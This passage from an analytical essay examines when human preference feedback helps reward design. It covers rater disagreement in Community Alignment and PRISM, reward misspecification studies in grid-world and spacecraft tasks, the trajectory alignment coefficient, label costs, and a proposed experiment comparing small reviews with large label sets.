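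This comes closer than any other published example to passing the whole test. Earlier work had shown that training on these votes made models less safe, but not which votes caused this. The reward model's accuracy on the votes could not have exposed the problem, because a model that penalized refusals would predict the votes better. The finding also led to changes in the training data. However, the researchers tested only a reward model and did not train a chatbot with it. The finding was also a reason to overrule the raters, so it is stronger evidence for studying feedback than for buying it.

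Readable principles can still mislead. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected to capture differences in values, answers that stressed sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Someone who hadn't read the examples might conclude that the raters disliked environmentalism, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on the same data could score environmental advice lower even where it is relevant.

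The principles in *Inverse Constitutional AI* also only correlate with the choices, and several different sets may fit equally well. A designer should treat each principle as a hypothesis and read a few dozen of the pairs behind it. Testing a principle may require new data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) builds such data by rewriting rejected answers according to the biases it has found in a reward model.

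### Who disagrees

An average can hide a group of people who consistently want something else. In Community Alignment, most raters preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A policy that always wrote lists would suit 82% of these raters and appear very successful. Collecting more comparisons would make the 82% estimate more precise, but the policy would still not suit the other 18%.

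Ordinary agreement statistics can't distinguish differences in taste from mistakes. Suppose that raters never make mistakes, and that 82% always choose the list and 18% always choose the paragraphs. Two raters picked at random agree with probability

0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70

By the formula used earlier to estimate accuracy, 70% agreement would mean that raters are right 82% of the time. If raters disagree because they make mistakes, the team needs more judgements, but if their tastes differ, it needs to give people different answers. A team can distinguish the two cases by showing the same rater several pairs that differ in the same way. A rater who makes random mistakes will agree with their own earlier choices about 70% of the time, and one with a settled preference will do so nearly always.

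*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) collects methods that treat disagreement between raters as information. Some group raters into hidden types, and others match a new user to a known type by asking a few well-chosen questions. The gains can be modest. Movva and colleagues used 16 of each rater's conversations to learn a personal weight for paragraphs versus lists, which improved predictions by only 1.1% on a standard accuracy measure. They personalized only formatting because adapting to someone's politics could trap that person in an echo chamber.

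PRISM was an early attempt to collect disagreement deliberately. It covers 8,011 conversations on values and controversial subjects between 1,396 raters and 21 language models. PRISM reported that people born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high and people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low, but it did not establish why. The principles extracted by *Inverse Constitutional AI* suggest that the first group liked concise answers and the second often wanted more detail.

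If that is right, a developer could add a length setting instead of building a separate model for each region. But the evidence consists of 30 pairs from one group and 80 from the other, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs used to generate them. They also warn that someone could pick whichever explanation of a group's choices supports a prejudice.

Recruiting varied raters is not enough if the answers they see are all alike. The raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from many models but differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model answered at all. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write four answers to each prompt that expressed diverse values. Those answers differed in content, such as whether they discussed social justice or took an optimistic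 view.

If every answer to a question takes the same moral position, raters from a hundred countries can't show that they disagree about that position. Movva and colleagues' method can detect this lack of variety before a team buys any labels, because it can find how the answers differ without knowing which ones people chose. The check is cheap for a team about to spend $72,000 on comparisons.

### Designers' own mistakes

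Feedback can also show designers that they have asked for the wrong thing. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 experts a smaller version of the grid world in which a creature must drink before it can eat. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward to try to keep the creature fed as much of the time as possible. Even in this simple world, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended.

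Many of the experts had scored each situation by how good it seemed, whereas the algorithm maximises the total over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 point per step for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being hungry and thirsty. This order is sensible, but if food and water are six moves apart, a creature that eats for ten steps, walks to the water, drinks and walks back earns 15.6 points in 23 steps, or 0.68 per step. One that stays by the water and never eats earns more than 0.7 per step, so the best policy under this reward is never to eat.

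Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had overfitted their reward, meaning that it worked well with their chosen algorithm or settings but another reward worked better across a wider range. The researchers' rankings of thousands of rewards under different settings were largely unrelated. A good score therefore doesn't show that a reward will still work after the team changes its training software.

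In the grid world, the time spent fed is easy to measure, so no human judge is needed to notice a starving creature. For tasks without such a measure, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a reward against a person's ranking of a few example behaviours. When there are no ties, its trajectory alignment coefficient is the number of pairs of behaviours that the reward and the person rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The *Gran Turismo* project used the same formula to filter its rewards.

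Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 on average, so this reward ranks that driver above a parked car, while most people would do the opposite. Four behaviours form six pairs, and the reward matches the human ranking on five of them. Alignment is the number of matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The designer can therefore find the problem without training a policy.

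In their experiment, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for the grid world after studying a ranking of 12 behaviours. They picked the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time using the ranking alone, 93% when they also saw each reward's alignment score, and 95% when a chart was added. They also found the work less demanding with this extra information. But the researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the time the creature spent fed, so the experiment shows that practitioners can use a perfect ranking but doesn't test whether a person can supply one.

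The follow-up used real human preferences and a harder task. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated spacecraft landing on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All of them could check which clip their reward favoured in each pair, but only six saw an alignment score. The table lists every participant's final reward, from the lowest alignment to the highest:

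| Alignment | Saw the score while tuning | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | No | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |

On average, the rewards of participants who saw the score led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The difference is barely statistically significant, and a single success accounts for the 20%.

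The individual weights are more informative than the averages. The three rewards with the lowest alignment scores all contained an obvious mistake. One gave the spacecraft points for crashing, even after its designer had adjusted the weights 79 times, and two gave it points for moving away from the pad. Among the other eight rewards, the alignment score was a poor predictor of successful landings. A reward that scored 0.61 produced none, while one that scored 0.62 produced only successful landings. The reward that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and no points for anything else. It ranks finished landings sensibly but gives the spacecraft no guidance on the way down.

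An alignment score can reveal that a reward contradicts its designer's wishes, but it can't show whether an algorithm will learn from that reward. A designer can use the score to discard the worst candidates before training, but should still watch the policies that result from the others.

The same 148 comparisons could also replace the tuning. Muslimani and colleagues fitted the eight weights to them automatically. The resulting policies landed on the pad 70% of the time with a new training method and 50% with the standard one, though this difference could be due to chance. At $3.58 each, the comparisons would cost about $530. Policies trained on the environment's own reward, which its developers wrote by hand, succeeded every time.

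### Would a few careful reviews do as well?

These findings may not justify buying thousands of labels. Many papers on human feedback report only scores, so nobody knows how often designers learned anything from the feedback. The papers that do report insights usually come from studies designed to find them. A team that buys 20,000 comparisons to train a reward model may never read any of them.

Small samples also provided much of the information. The raters gave the humanoid the lowest naturalness rating 70 times out of 73, so the first five ratings would have led to the same conclusion. In the grid world, alignment scores from 12 behaviours closely tracked those from 1,200, which is less surprising given that a full ranking of 12 behaviours contains 66 pairs. The person whose comments improved the *Gran Turismo* search wrote only four per search.

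A reward model does not come with an explanation of what it has learned. Movva and colleagues' readable features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting raters' choices, leaving the rest unexplained. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that even a reward model with a low error on its data can produce a policy far worse than the best one.

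Reward models are hard to read partly because of how people choose to build them. REvolve's rewards are code that a person can read, and a reward model can be a short weighted sum. In Muslimani and colleagues' 2026 study, people ranked videos of *Gran Turismo* races from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 comparisons. The model trained for aggression had a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and a collision penalty near zero, while the one trained for timidity had no weight on overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4. These numbers show a designer what each style meant to the people who judged it. But such a model can only use features that somebody thought to include, so it would not suit a chatbot. For larger models, *From Weights to Words* (2026) tries to put what a preference model has inferred into ordinary language that people can edit.

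A small review is likely to miss rare faults. If a fault appears in a fraction f of outputs, a random sample of n outputs has a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of including at least one example.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that 30 reviews include one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 6% | 1,497 |

Groups of people can be just as easy to miss. A panel of 12 reviewers has a 54% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of users.

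Finding a pattern in raters' choices takes more data than finding a faulty output, because a single example can't establish a pattern. In 16% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, the answers differed in whether they refused, and this had a large effect on raters' choices. A rough calculation suggests that about 500 random comparisons, costing $1,800, would usually be enough to detect that effect. In PRISM, answers that gave substantive information about abortion had a predicted win rate 11 points higher, but only 4% of pairs differed in this way. Detecting that effect would take about 16,000 comparisons, costing $58,000. Searching for many patterns at once would take even more comparisons, since some patterns will appear by chance.

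A team needs far fewer labels once it knows what to look for. It could detect the preference about abortion with about 650 comparisons, costing $2,300, if it chose only pairs that differ in this way. It could also recruit members of a small group directly instead of relying on a large sample to include them. Collecting thousands of labels is therefore most justified for finding faults that nobody suspects. Even then, a team should first analyse the comparisons it already has or can download for free, as Movva and colleagues did. More labels won't expose an error that most raters share, such as approving a wrong answer because it is persuasive.

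### An experiment that could settle it

The existing studies don't compare a few careful reviews with thousands of labels. To do so, researchers could take a trained policy, plant faults that don't change its score, and give the same policy to teams of designers. The faults could appear in 20%, 2% and 0.2% of outputs, and another could affect only a small group of users.

Each team would begin by writing down what it thinks is wrong and what it would do next, so that the researchers could tell later what it had learned. The researchers would then assign the teams at random to receive one of the following:

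- scores alone;
- 30 careful written reviews by people;
- 3,000 human comparisons and a tool for finding patterns in them;
- reviews written by a model.

Afterwards, the teams would revise their lists and plans. The researchers would count the planted faults each team found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent. They would also carry out both the original and the revised plans and have new raters compare the resulting policies, because a finding matters little if it doesn't improve the next decision. A second project with the same teams would show whether they could reuse what they had learned.

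About 20 teams per condition, or 80 in total, would be enough to distinguish a method that finds a given fault 80% of the time from one that finds it 40% of the time. By comparison, each of Muslimani and colleagues' studies had 11 participants in all.

The feedback would cost much less than the designers' time. With reviewers paid $40 an hour and the vendor's margin included, 30 reviews at 15 minutes each would cost about $450, and 3,000 comparisons would cost about $10,700. Both sets would almost certainly contain examples of the most common fault, so the extra $10,250 would have to be justified by finding rarer ones. The 3,000 comparisons would show 6,000 outputs, about 12 of which would contain the rarest fault, and the experiment would have to measure whether anyone notices those 12.
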